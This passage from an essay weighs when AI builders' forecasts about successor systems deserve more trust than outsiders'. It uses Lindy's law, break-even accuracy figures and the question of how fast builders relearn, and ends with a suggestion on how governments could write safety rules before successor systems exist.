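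Lindy's law can turn these thresholds into rough time limits. If only an advance as large as the transformer counts as a change, the builder in the first row is the better guide for about 22 years, and the builder in the last row for about six. If an advance as large as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is enough, the limits fall to five years for the first builder and about a year and a half for the last. These figures also assume that neither person's accuracy declines with distance, which favors both.

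Every successor system changes some method, so "methods persist" must refer to the methods a particular claim depends on. Replacing the attention mechanism may invalidate an estimate of memory use without affecting an estimate of chip failures. The same builder can therefore meet the threshold for one claim but not another.

People can sometimes consult both the builder and the outsider. At the break-even point, each is right 65 per cent of the time. If they independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, that answer is right about 78 per cent of the time.

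### Will builders relearn fastest?

A defender of builders could accept all this and reply that builders will be the first to study the successor. They have the chips, the test software and practice in diagnosing failed runs, so they should understand the new system before anyone else. The rapid spread of reasoning models supports this. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two major changes in the discovery of cancer drugs, likewise argues that how well established firms do depends on their access to new skills as well as the loss of old ones.

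But fast learning improves a builder's judgment only after the learning has happened. Suppose that after a change in methods, six months of experiments would raise the builder's accuracy from 55 to 80 per cent. The builder would then be a better guide than the outsider whether or not methods had changed, so it would make sense to ask the builder again. A forecast made before the experiments still has only a 55 per cent chance of being right if the methods change.

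Some builders may already have done those experiments in private. If so, their forecasts deserve more weight, and outsiders should ask what the team built, at what scale, and what results it has seen. A builder who can't disclose the details could let an independent evaluator check them. Without disclosure or an independent check, outsiders can't tell whether a forecast is based on results or hope.

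Fast learning makes builders more credible when they predict that a known engineering problem can be solved, as Haohai Sun did for linear attention. But a builder can correctly predict that a new system will work without being able to predict how it will behave.

If a small company develops the successor, its staff will study it first, and builders at the large laboratories may have to wait for a paper or a product. The large laboratories could still sell most of the new systems, because they have the computing power and the customers. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* describes earlier research in which established firms fell behind newcomers in research and development, even where other assets helped them keep their market share. A laboratory's later success in selling a successor therefore wouldn't show that its early forecasts had been right.

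Some decisions can't wait until builders have relearned. For instance, a government may have to write safety rules before the successor exists. It could ask builders now which tests would show that present safety training had failed, require those tests on the successor's first small versions, and set a date to reconsider the rules when the results arrive.
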